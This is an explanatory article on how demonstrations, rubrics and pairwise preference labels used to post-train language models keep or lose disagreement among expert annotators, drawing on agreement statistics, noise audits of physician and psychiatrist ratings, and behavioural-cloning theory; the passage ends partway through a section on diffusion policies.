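# What demonstrations, rubrics and pairwise labels keep of expert disagreement

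## Three ways to record expert judgment, and a case on which experts split

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then train them further on material from people, a stage called post-training. In medicine, law, finance or research design, those people can be practising professionals, who record their judgment in one of three formats. They can write a complete answer for the model to imitate (a demonstration), write a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers (a rubric), or read two answers and mark which one they prefer (a pairwise label).

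Equally well-qualified professionals often reach different conclusions about the same diagnosis, lawsuit or study. How much of that disagreement remains in a trained model depends partly on the format used to record their judgments, since each format can record a different part of it, and partly on what the developer does with the data afterwards.

### From the expert to the model

Demonstrations take the shortest route. The expert receives a prompt, such as a patient's history and a question, and writes the answer she would want to see. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model so that it assigns a high probability to that answer. Researchers call the model in training the policy, write it as π, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*. Fine-tuning minimises

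$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the *t*-th token (a word or part of a word) of the expert's answer. It is one form of behavioural cloning, which means learning a policy by supervised imitation of demonstrated actions. The formula contains one answer per demonstration. An alternative that the expert considered and rejected enters only if she wrote about it, and the course her colleague would have taken enters only if the developer asked the colleague too.

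Pairwise labels need more machinery. The recipe that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as canonical comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built InstructGPT at OpenAI with about 40 contractors. Demonstrations on some 13,000 prompts gave them a fine-tuned starting model. On 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. From the pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the odds of a labeller preferring one answer to the other (the Bradley–Terry model). Reinforcement learning came last: the policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with high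 scores. In its basic form the quantity to maximise was the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where *r* is the reward model's score and the second term penalises drift away from the fine-tuned starting model, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

One person's ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a dataset of pairwise labels can be large but contain few independent opinions. The labels also differ from the answer key to a mathematics test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree.

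Rubrics came to language models from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how they were first used to grade models and then also to train them. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with 182 lawyers and finance professionals, the professional who wrote each question also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for grading answers. Each criterion has a whole-number weight between −10 and +10, excluding zero, with negative weights for faults. For example, a question on bank liquidity gives +10 to an answer that states the liquidity ratio correctly. A second professional in the same field then reviewed and edited the work. A language model judges whether each criterion is present in an answer, and the score is the sum of the weights of those present divided by the sum of all the positive weights.

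Akyürek and colleagues use the score to test models. A developer can also train a model with a rubric score by using it in place of the reward model's number. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small model write 16 answers to each prompt and a judge model score them against a rubric for that prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to favour the better-scoring answers. They tried both a fixed weighted sum and a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. The single rating did better overall, but it lets the judge depart from the experts' weights.

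The same researchers compared formats on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. A model fine-tuned on expert answers scored 20.4%, and one trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. HealthBench is itself scored by rubric, which presumably favours training on rubrics, but the gap helps explain why developers have adopted the format. Gunjal and colleagues got a similar score, 35.9%, by training on rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer. Producing rubrics this way is cheap, but a treatment chosen by the one author of the reference answer can become an "essential" criterion without a second expert having considered it.

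### Ten specialists and one patient

Suppose ten specialists read the same patient's file and rank three options. Six put surgery first, drugs second and waiting third. Four put drugs first, waiting second and surgery last. The reason for the split is open for now. Some specialists may have made a mistake, some might answer differently next week, or they may weigh the risk of an operation differently.

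The experts' rankings contain more information than the six-to-four split. Six experts rank surgery first and four rank it last, but all ten prefer drugs to waiting.

A single demonstration keeps very little of this disagreement. If the developer asks one of the six, the result is a well-argued recommendation to operate. The expert may mention drugs as a fallback, but the text probably won't show that four colleagues would rather do nothing than operate.

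A single rubric can keep its author's whole ranking. Say that a specialist from the six gives +6 for a correct account of the diagnosis, +10 for recommending surgery and −8 for recommending waiting, while one from the four gives +6 for the diagnosis, +10 for drugs and −8 for surgery. With the scoring rule of Akyürek and colleagues, and three answers that all get the diagnosis right, the scores are:

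| The answer recommends | Rubric by one of the six | Rubric by one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1.00 | −0.125 |
| Drugs | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| Waiting | −0.125 | 0.375 |

Each column reproduces its author's order of preference, and the shared criterion on diagnosis reflects a point on which both experts agree. Neither column shows that the other expert disagrees. The answer that recommends surgery is rated perfect or worse than useless, depending on which expert the developer hired.

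A majority label records only the option that wins a vote, so it keeps almost nothing about the ten specialists who voted. They prefer surgery to drugs by six votes to four, and drugs to waiting by ten to zero. The dataset records "surgery" for the first pair and "drugs" for the second. The two entries have the same form and count equally in training, although the specialists were divided on the first and unanimous on the second. A soft label would keep the vote shares, 60/40 and 100/0. In this case, the shares for all three pairs are enough to reconstruct the two camps, but they don't show who belongs to each or why.

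A full record, which hardly anyone collects, would hold all ten rankings, with an identifier for each specialist so that a researcher could follow the same person across cases. It would include each specialist's reasons, how sure they were, and what they assumed about details missing from the patient's file, such as her age or her fear of operations. It would also include a second verdict from each specialist some weeks later, and another after they had heard each other's arguments.

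The same pattern is easy to find outside medicine. Six of ten lawyers might rank litigating first, settling second and dropping the claim last, while the other four rank settling first, dropping the claim second and litigating last. Six of ten methodologists might rank a randomised trial first, an analysis of existing records second and a small pilot last, while the other four rank the records first, the pilot second and the trial last because they object to withholding the treatment from a control group.

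### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the contractors who produced their training data. The ten specialists in our case form 45 pairs, and 21 of those pairs agree on surgery against drugs (15 within the group of six and 6 within the group of four). That is 47%, slightly below the 50% expected if each specialist had tossed a coin. All 45 pairs agree on drugs against waiting.

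Coins are the trouble with raw agreement, since two judges who pay no attention to the case will still coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To get $P_e$, one takes the share of cases to which each judge gave a particular verdict, multiplies the two shares, and adds up the products for all the verdicts, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

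Suppose two specialists review the same 100 cases, and each recommends surgery in 95 and advises against it in five. They never advise against it in the same case, so they agree only on the 90 cases where both recommend surgery. Raw agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each had recommended surgery in half the cases, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

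Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so comparing kappas across tasks is risky. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a paper on tumour images, mentions this dependence in passing. The usual verbal grades for kappa also deserve some suspicion. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read shoulder fractures, applies the standard bands, with 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but calls them arbitrary.

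Akyürek and colleagues report that independent experts accepted 93.9% of the rubric criteria as justified, and that two experts who graded whether the same answers met the criteria reached a kappa of 0.589. Neither figure measures whether two lawyers would write the same rubric. A lawyer can accept a criterion as accurate and relevant even if she would never have thought of writing it.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can count a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical ratings, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the raters or from error.

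Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) computed both in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written answers to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers. On the scale for how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI, alpha was −0.203, which means the raters disagreed more than chance would predict. By convention, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. These figures are low for trained people with a shared rubric, though they come from only three raters in a field with few objective tests. A coefficient of this kind cannot by itself show whether the raters were careless or held different views of good care.

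### Where the minority view can drop out

The simplest way to leave out the view of the four specialists in the minority is not to ask them. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one contractor each because of cost, and they acknowledge that several labels per example would have helped to show where contractors disagree. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and collecting ten opinions on every case costs ten times as much as collecting one. A developer who consults only one specialist has a 40% chance of choosing someone from the minority, in which case the dataset omits the majority view. Whichever specialist the developer consults, the dataset shows no disagreement, and no later method can recover the opinions that nobody recorded.

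Filtering removes opinions, or the people who hold them, during quality control. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. Similarly, a reviewer who belongs to the four may strike "recommends surgery" from a colleague's rubric as an error. Such checks also catch real errors. A developer who keeps the earlier drafts and the rejected labels can undo the damage.

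Averaging uses every expert's rating but discards the spread. On the scale for an AI's limits, one of the three psychiatrists gave 170 answers a 4, and a colleague gave 163 of those answers a 2. The midpoint is 3, which neither of them chose. Jafari and colleagues argue that averages like this reflect no clinician's actual judgment. A majority vote returns a position that people hold, but it drops the minority's position even when four people hold it.

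Optimisation can remove disagreement that the reward model has captured. Suppose a reward model is trained on all ten votes and learns the 60/40 split exactly. It gives surgery the higher score, so a policy that only maximises the score will recommend surgery every time, whereas a random specialist would recommend it six times in ten. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimiser that extracts whatever reward is available, and here the policy earns the most reward by never recommending drugs as the first choice. The penalty on drift in the InstructGPT objective can leave some probability on drugs, but how much depends on β and the starting model as well as on the specialists' votes.

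## Error, inconsistency and principled difference among experts

How a developer should handle the six-to-four split among the ten specialists depends on its cause. A developer would want to correct errors, average out inconsistency and keep principled differences. A difference is principled when competent, informed experts still disagree because they hold different professional theories, risk tolerances or values. The dataset contains the same 60/40 split whichever of the three caused it.

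### Bias, noise and a panel of three

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a judgment as a measurement, with the mind as the instrument. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply their accounting to cancer treatment. It starts from the gap between each judgment and the correct answer. Bias is the average gap, and noise is how widely the gaps scatter around that average (their standard deviation). Squaring the gaps and averaging them gives

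$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

Judges who are all 3 points too high have a mean squared error of 9, and so do judges who are right on average but scatter with a standard deviation of 3. The scatter across a whole panel, called system noise, divides again:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

Level noise is stable differences between judges in overall severity. Pattern noise is the remaining differences in how they respond to particular cases. An oncologist who draws a larger outline than her colleagues around every tumour adds level noise, and one who does so only for certain kinds of tumour adds pattern noise. Occasion noise, the variation in one judge's verdict on the same case at different times, is part of pattern noise. Wahid and colleagues give tiredness and time pressure as typical causes.

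Suppose three specialists rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they would recommend surgery for each of three patients.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Specialist's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Specialist B | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Specialist C | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Patient's mean | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The specialists' means are 6, 5 and 4, so the squared level noise is their variance, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. Specialist A rates one point above the panel overall, so A's expected rating for Patient 1 is 5 (the patient's mean of 4, plus 1). A gives a 7, and the remaining 2 points contribute to pattern noise. This remainder is +2 or −2 in six of the nine cells and 0 in the other three, so the squared pattern noise is 24 / 9, or 2.67. Squared level noise and squared pattern noise add up to 3.33, which is also the average variance within the three patients' columns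 (6, 2 and 2). These calculations don't require the correct ratings. If those turned out to be 3, 4 and 5, the panel would have a bias of 1 and a mean squared error of 4.33.

The table doesn't show why A gave Patient 1 an extra 2 points. A may have a considered view about operating on such patients, may have misread the file, or may have just come from an operation that went well. Level noise is no easier to interpret, since C's low ratings could come from a settled aversion to surgical risk. The book defines noise as *unwanted* variability in judgments that should ideally be identical. The dispute is about whether the ten specialists' judgments should be identical, and calling their whole spread noise would assume that they should.

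Judgments vary somewhat even on questions where no professional theory could be at stake. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) asked people about everyday matters, such as whether the statement "He drinks milk" is plausible. They found appreciable level and pattern noise, although they measure pattern noise differently from the book. Experts probably show such noise on hard cases too.

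### What 60,896 judgments by physicians can and cannot separate

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on the clinical benchmark HealthBench. Each case consists of one conversation, one AI answer and one rubric criterion, which a physician marks as met or not met. The data contain 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

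The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so there was little level noise. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of splits by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance, mostly because answers meet some criteria more often than others. It explained much less of the variance in whether physicians disagreed (between 3.6% and 6.9%). Neither factor explains the remaining 81.8% of the variance in the labels.

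Borgohain and Mariathas treat this residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which somewhat overstates that noise. Their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion, but none for the individual answer. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the answers also ends up in the residual. The rate of splits gives a better estimate of the disagreement. With two graders and yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate of splits. That variance is about 0.11 here, out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement makes up around 60% of the variance, and nearly all of that is pattern or occasion noise.

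These data can't separate error from principled difference, because the median case had two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. If all physicians shared one view of every case but each made a mistake about 13% of the time, two graders would disagree on roughly 22.5% of cases, whenever one made a mistake and the other did not. The dataset would look the same if physicians never made mistakes but the profession were evenly divided on 45% of cases, since two graders picked at random would take opposite sides in half of those.

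Ten graders per case would help distinguish slips from a divided profession, since slips would mostly produce votes of nine to one or eight to two, and a divided profession would produce votes near five to five. But a five-to-five vote could also come from ten undecided physicians, and only a second rating by the same people would distinguish them from two settled camps. The existing data contain slight evidence of settled differences. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician handles each criterion, the term absorbed about half of the criterion's share, which suggests that some physicians consistently read the same wording more strictly than others.

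The researchers also found that medical specialty, wording and length were poor predictors of a split, and that missing information was a better one. Physicians had separately tagged the conversations behind 8,526 of the cases by type of uncertainty. Splits occurred in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was unclear, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Missing or unclear information multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, while medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25). But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

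Physicians split on the hedging criteria 19.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any group of criteria. This does not show that they agree about medicine where medicine is uncertain, because they were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that an answer admits the uncertainty.

### Three psychiatrists who explained themselves

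Jafari and colleagues studied far fewer raters, only three psychiatrists, but also interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings. Reliability was poor on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087, for how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three raters' scores would raise these figures only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

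Jafari and colleagues stress that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Ratings there differed from one another by an average of 0.598 and 0.566 points on the five-point scales, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. However, their table shows a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The differences between topics are modest, but experts tended to agree less when the stakes were higher.

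Level noise was much larger here than among the HealthBench physicians. Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19 across all scales and C averaged 3.64. In comparisons between the two, A gave the higher rating 52% of the time and C 15%. The interviews suggest that the gap came from different priorities. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass any answer that could not. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the person close the chat. C put cultural context first and held the answers to the strictest standard.

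The scale for an AI's limits is the clearest example. C gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Hardly any answer did, and C gave 92% of them a 2. A was satisfied if an answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both rules are easy to state and apply consistently, and a psychiatrist could defend either one, which is good evidence of a principled difference. A more exact rubric might have made the two ratings agree by prescribing one rule, but A and C would still have disagreed about which rule to prescribe.

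The evidence is weaker for the other scales. B's ratings for empathy and for an AI's limits correlated at 0.90, so B may have been rating one overall impression twice. Across all raters, the severity of a possible harm and its likelihood correlated at 0.91, although the rubric treats them as separate questions. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so the study has no measure of occasion noise. Each of the three outlooks also has only one rater, so one can't tell whether C's ratings reflect a school of psychiatry or only C's own views. All three raters trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement exists, which other panels would have to replicate before anyone drew broader conclusions.

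### Ten materials scientists and a formula

Experts can also differ from an official standard while agreeing with one another. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) tested for this with diagrams of the energies that electrons can have in a crystal. Physicists look in these diagrams for "flat bands", nearly level lines close to the energy up to which electrons fill the available states, because electrons in such bands interact strongly. The researchers' formula for flatness finds the narrowest band that stays close to that energy along at least half of the diagram. Ten experts looked at the same 200 pairs of crystals and picked the crystal in each pair with the flatter band.

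The experts' majority agreed with the formula on 83% of the pairs where both gave a verdict. The other 17% could be mistakes, and Okabe and colleagues worked out what independent mistakes would look like. If two experts depart from the formula at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and do so independently, they should disagree with each other at a rate of

$$e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1).$$

Two experts who each depart from the reference label on 20% of the pairs should disagree with each other on 32% of them, if they depart from it independently. They will disagree less often if they tend to depart from it on the same pairs. Of the 45 possible combinations of two experts among the ten, 44 disagreed less often than independence predicts.

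This count isn't decisive, because hard pairs alone can make experts look as though they share a criterion. Suppose half the pairs are easy and nobody gets them wrong, and everyone has a 40% chance of error on the rest. Each expert's overall error rate is 20%, so the prediction is still 32%. The actual rate of disagreement is zero on the easy half and 48% on the hard half, or 24% overall.

Okabe and colleagues therefore compared experts only on pairs of similar difficulty, which they measured by how far apart the formula placed the two crystals. The experts still disagreed 7.5 percentage points less than predicted. The researchers then simulated experts who had no shared criterion but did find some pairs hard. In the simulation, a hard pair could lower agreement with the formula to 50%, the level of chance, but no further. The simulated gap averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5 in 400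 runs, though the count of 44 out of 45 did appear in 4% to 9% of runs. On six of the real pairs, at least 80% of the experts who gave a verdict chose against the formula, a shared preference that guessing on hard pairs would not produce.

The researchers also estimated that 5% of the labels in a larger training set were plain reversals of what the expert meant (95% interval about 1% to 9%), whereas 21% of the votes went against the formula. A developer who treated the formula as the truth would have thrown out many considered judgments as errors.

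Experts who share a criterion can still all be wrong. All ten experts saw the same kind of image, and an AI model that was given those images agreed with the majority on 25 of the 27 pairs where the majority and the formula differed. The experts were responding to something visible in the images, which could be real physics or a quirk of the display. Instructions may also have influenced their choices, since the guidance for the training set was to favour flat regions isolated from other bands, and the formula does not measure isolation.

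The same comparison could help with the ten specialists if each judged a few hundred patients, though it can't be made with only one. Two members of the same school would depart from the majority on the same patients, so they would disagree with each other less often than if their errors were independent.

### Asking the same experts again

The most direct check on inconsistency is to have experts rate a case again once they have probably forgotten it. Half the average squared gap between an expert's two ratings estimates the squared occasion noise, and in a large table the rest of the pattern noise is stable. In the ten-specialist case, the second vote might again be six to four. The division is stable if the same four people prefer drugs, but much of it is indecision if two of them have switched sides with two of the six.

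Occasion noise can be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and reached the same verdict both times in only 53% of borderline cases. In other research they cite, agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%. The designs differ, but if experts agree with themselves hardly more often than with their colleagues, they are unlikely to belong to distinct schools. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of their residual, but they have no data to confirm this.

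An annotator can give an item the same label every time and still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a statistical model of labelling that separates the difficulty of an item, the stable tendencies of each annotator and the variation within one person across trials. Its example of a stable tendency is an annotator without medical knowledge who, in two separate trials, marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The paper also allows for a version of the model in which each annotator has an individual truth. In that version, repeat ratings measure how far annotators stray from their own view, but not whether that view is sound.

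### Filling in the missing facts

Experts who read the same file may picture different patients. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that a response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that raters have to imagine who is receiving it. The HealthBench result on missing context also suggests this. A researcher can test for it by giving the experts the missing details and asking them to vote again. If the four specialists had pictured a frail 85-year-old and the six a healthy 50-year-old, stating the patient's age might produce a unanimous vote.

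HealthBench offers only indirect support, since nobody supplied the missing context and measured the effect. Conversations that lack context may also differ from the others in other ways. If experts still disagree once they have the extra facts, their disagreement isn't necessarily principled, because they may be making different assumptions about something else that is missing. New facts can also divide a panel that used to agree. Once the specialists learn that the patient is terrified of operations, they may disagree about how much that fear should count.

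### Written reasons, checked by their authors and by colleagues

When experts write down their reasons, others can check them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a language task in which annotators decide whether a sentence is true, false or neither, given that another sentence is true. Four annotators labelled 500 items drawn from a collection known for disagreement. They could choose more than one label per item but had to give a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether the reason in each pair made sense for its label. They judged all the pairs, including their own, without seeing names, and made 7,732 judgments in total.

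Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotator who assigned it later approves none of the reasons given for it. This criterion is neat because it holds annotators to their own standards rather than the majority's. By this test, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that annotators stood by, and to 0.69 when they kept those that at least two of the annotator's three colleagues accepted. Some disagreement remained, with an average of 1.50 accepted labels per item after annotators checked their own, down from 1.76.

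The study also shows that unpopularity is a poor sign of error. Another project had collected labels from 100 crowd workers for each of the same items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the 100 labels with the least support among those workers, and only 35 were errors according to the later judgment of the annotators who had given them. Ranking the labels by the other annotators' verdicts on the written reasons did better, with 47 errors in the top 100.

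However, annotators and their colleagues can disagree about whether an annotator's reason is valid. One item pairs the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator called the claim false because the text gives cents and not dollars. The annotator later rejected that reason, but two of the three colleagues accepted it. In other cases, annotators stood by a reason that their colleagues rejected. Of the rejected reasons for "neither", 60% were rejected only because of the colleagues' votes. Deleting such labels would raise the agreement figure whether or not the colleagues were right. An annotator's change of mind may not show that the original reason was wrong either, since the annotators read everyone's reasons before they judged their own. The findings also come from four people who know linguistics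 and worked on short sentences, so they may not apply to ten surgeons with a patient.

A judgment can be wrong even when the reason for it is coherent. For example, a specialist might recommend surgery because she believes the operation kills only 1% of patients of that age, when it actually kills 6%. Her recommendation follows from the figure, and colleagues who learned from the same outdated textbook will approve it. Conversely, experts sometimes judge well without being able to explain why. Okabe and colleagues believe that their experts applied a criterion the experts could not have written down. Checking written reasons therefore favours experts who are articulate.

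### Talking it over and waiting for the outcome

Discussion can expose an oversight within minutes. If one of the six points to a scan in the file that makes surgery look safer, and three of the four say they had missed it, the disagreement was mostly error. But people also defer to senior colleagues or to the majority. Wahid and colleagues warn that hospital tumour boards, where doctors discuss difficult cases together, can spread errors in this way, and suggest that members record their recommendations separately before the discussion. A private vote afterwards would help for the same reason.

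Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could have settled the differences among their three psychiatrists, because agreement would have required one of them to give up a clinical philosophy. They may well be right, but they did not test this by bringing the psychiatrists together after the ratings. If the psychiatrists had still disagreed after talking, a principled difference would have been more likely but not certain, because people also hold out from stubbornness.

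Later outcomes can settle some diagnoses without relying on opinion, as when a biopsy confirms or rules out a tumour. Treatment choices are harder to check. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, point out that a judgment that one therapy will work better than another often cannot be verified, because nobody sees what the other therapy would have done for the same patient. If the patient has the operation and dies, the six may still have given the best advice that the file allowed. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* describes a method that separates error due to the limits of the available evidence from error due to inconsistent use of it. The method needs many judgments with known outcomes, which in mental health may take years to emerge. One of the psychiatrists remarked that a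 reassuring answer can feel supportive today and delay treatment for years.

Randomised trials make up for the missing comparison by averaging over many patients, and their results can correct an expert who has the survival rates wrong. They do not determine how much weight a risk should get. If a trial found that surgery adds two years of life on average and kills 3% of patients during the operation, the six and the four could all accept those figures and still vote as they did before.

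## Demonstrations from experts who take different paths

Suppose the ten specialists have a principled disagreement, and a developer asks each to write the plan they would follow for the patient. A model trained on the ten plans might recommend surgery about six times in ten, recommend it every time, or produce a compromise that none of the ten would accept. The result depends mainly on the kind of output the model produces and on how many specialists wrote about the same patient.

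Much of the theory comes from robotics, where researchers have used behavioural cloning for decades and people often demonstrate the same task in different ways. Roboticists call such data multimodal because one situation has several modes, or distinct clusters of valid actions.

### Why a model averages doses but not words

Take a question with a numerical answer. Six experts would give the patient 10 units of a drug and four would give none. If the model outputs a single number *f* and training minimises the squared error, the average loss is

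$$L(f) = 0.6\,(10 - f)^2 + 0.4\,f^2.$$

The slope of the loss, 2*f* − 12, is zero at *f* = 6. The loss there is 24, compared with 40 for a dose of 10 and 60 for no drug, so training moves the model towards a dose that no expert chose. Adding more experts who split in the same way doesn't help, because the mean stays at 6.

A compromise between experts' demonstrations can fail, though sometimes it is harmless. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that can reach one point with different sets of joint angles. If the arm uses the average of those angles, it may not reach that point.

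Now suppose the model gives surgery a probability *p* and drugs the remaining 1 − *p*. Supervised fine-tuning uses a loss called cross-entropy, which here averages to

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it is 0.673 (with natural logarithms), so the ideal model reproduces the 60/40 split. Raising *p* to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.984, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, because the model then gives almost no probability to plans that four specialists wrote.

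The choice of loss is only part of the explanation, because the result also depends on which distributions the model can express. If a model can only express a bell curve of fixed width, minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising squared error, and the curve's peak is still at 6. A language model has a separate score for every token in its vocabulary, so it can give 60% to "10", 40% to "0" and almost nothing to "6", even though 6 lies between them. It also conditions each token on the text before it, so an answer that opens by recommending surgery should continue like the plans of the six experts who recommended it.

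### How two plans can still mix

A language model can nevertheless combine parts of different plans. Say the six write "stop the blood thinner, then operate" and the four write "continue the blood thinner and start the drug". A model that has learned how often each step occurs, but not which steps belong together, will stop the blood thinner and start the drug in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of its answers. In another 24% it will continue the blood thinner and operate, so almost half of its plans would match no specialist's.

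Cross-entropy penalises such combinations, and an ideal model that sees the whole text would avoid them. The risk is greater when the linked steps are far apart in a long answer, or when the model cannot see the earlier step, for instance because it gives advice at each visit based only on the latest test results.

Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, prove that this kind of mixing can fail badly, even with unlimited data. Their experts are Pareto-optimal, meaning that none of them could do better on one goal without doing worse on another. In a task they construct, cloning the pooled demonstrations gives a policy that another policy beats on every goal. The gap is a third of the highest total reward possible. They illustrate the problem with a car that learns from one driver who values speed and another who values safety, and then drives fast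 in some places and cautiously in others. The theorem shows only that such tasks exist, and some mixtures will work well enough.

Robots can also change strategy partway through a task. They typically plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and plan again. If each plan is drawn at random without regard to the last, a robot that can put away two shoes in either order may start towards one and then turn to the other. In *IMLE Policy*, Rana, Lee and colleagues (2025) regard this as a problem for any policy that captures several modes accurately. To address it, they draw a batch of candidate plans and carry out the one closest to the unfinished part of the previous plan, with an occasional random reset.

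Earlier text in a conversation also keeps the model on the approach it has already taken. But if a patient opens a new conversation a week later, the model samples an approach again and might give the other group's advice halfway through a treatment.

### Policies built to hold several modes

For doses, joint angles and other continuous quantities, a policy needs some extra machinery to keep two modes apart. One option is a latent variable, an additional input *z* that acts as a code for the strategy. During training, an encoder network sees the expert's action *a* in situation *s* and produces a code, from which a decoder network reconstructs the action. In use there is no expert action to encode, so the policy draws a code at random from a distribution called the prior. To make that work, training also penalises any difference between the encoder's codes and the prior:

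$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a, s)\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reaches zero only when the code is unrelated to the expert's action. The code is then no help in distinguishing an expert who gave 10 units from one who gave none, and a decoder trained on squared error goes back to predicting 6.

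Datres and colleagues show that the code carries at most *C*/β units of information about the action, where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on β. Identifying the side of a 60/40 split without error takes 0.673 units, the same figure as the minimum cross-entropy above. If *C* were 5, a code trained with a β of 10 could carry at most 0.5 units, too little to separate the two groups reliably. A β of 10 is the default in ACT, a widely used robot-learning method, and Datres and colleagues conclude that this default probably produces policies with a single mode. In their simulated navigation tasks, where the number of valid routes was known, raising β reduced the code's information about the route, and the success rate collapsed as well.

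Diffusion and flow policies start from random noise instead of such a code, and transform it over several steps into an action. Because this transformation is smooth, similar noise produces similar actions, so between the noise that leads to 10 units and the noise that leads to none there must be some that leads to 6. How often the policy produces an in-between dose depends on how sharply its output can change. Suppose the noise is a single standard normal variable and the dose moves in a straight line from 10 to 0 around the point that splits the noise 60/40. If the dose changes by 100 units for each unit of noise, about 4% of draws give a dose between 0 and 10, compared with about 37% if it changes by only 10 units.

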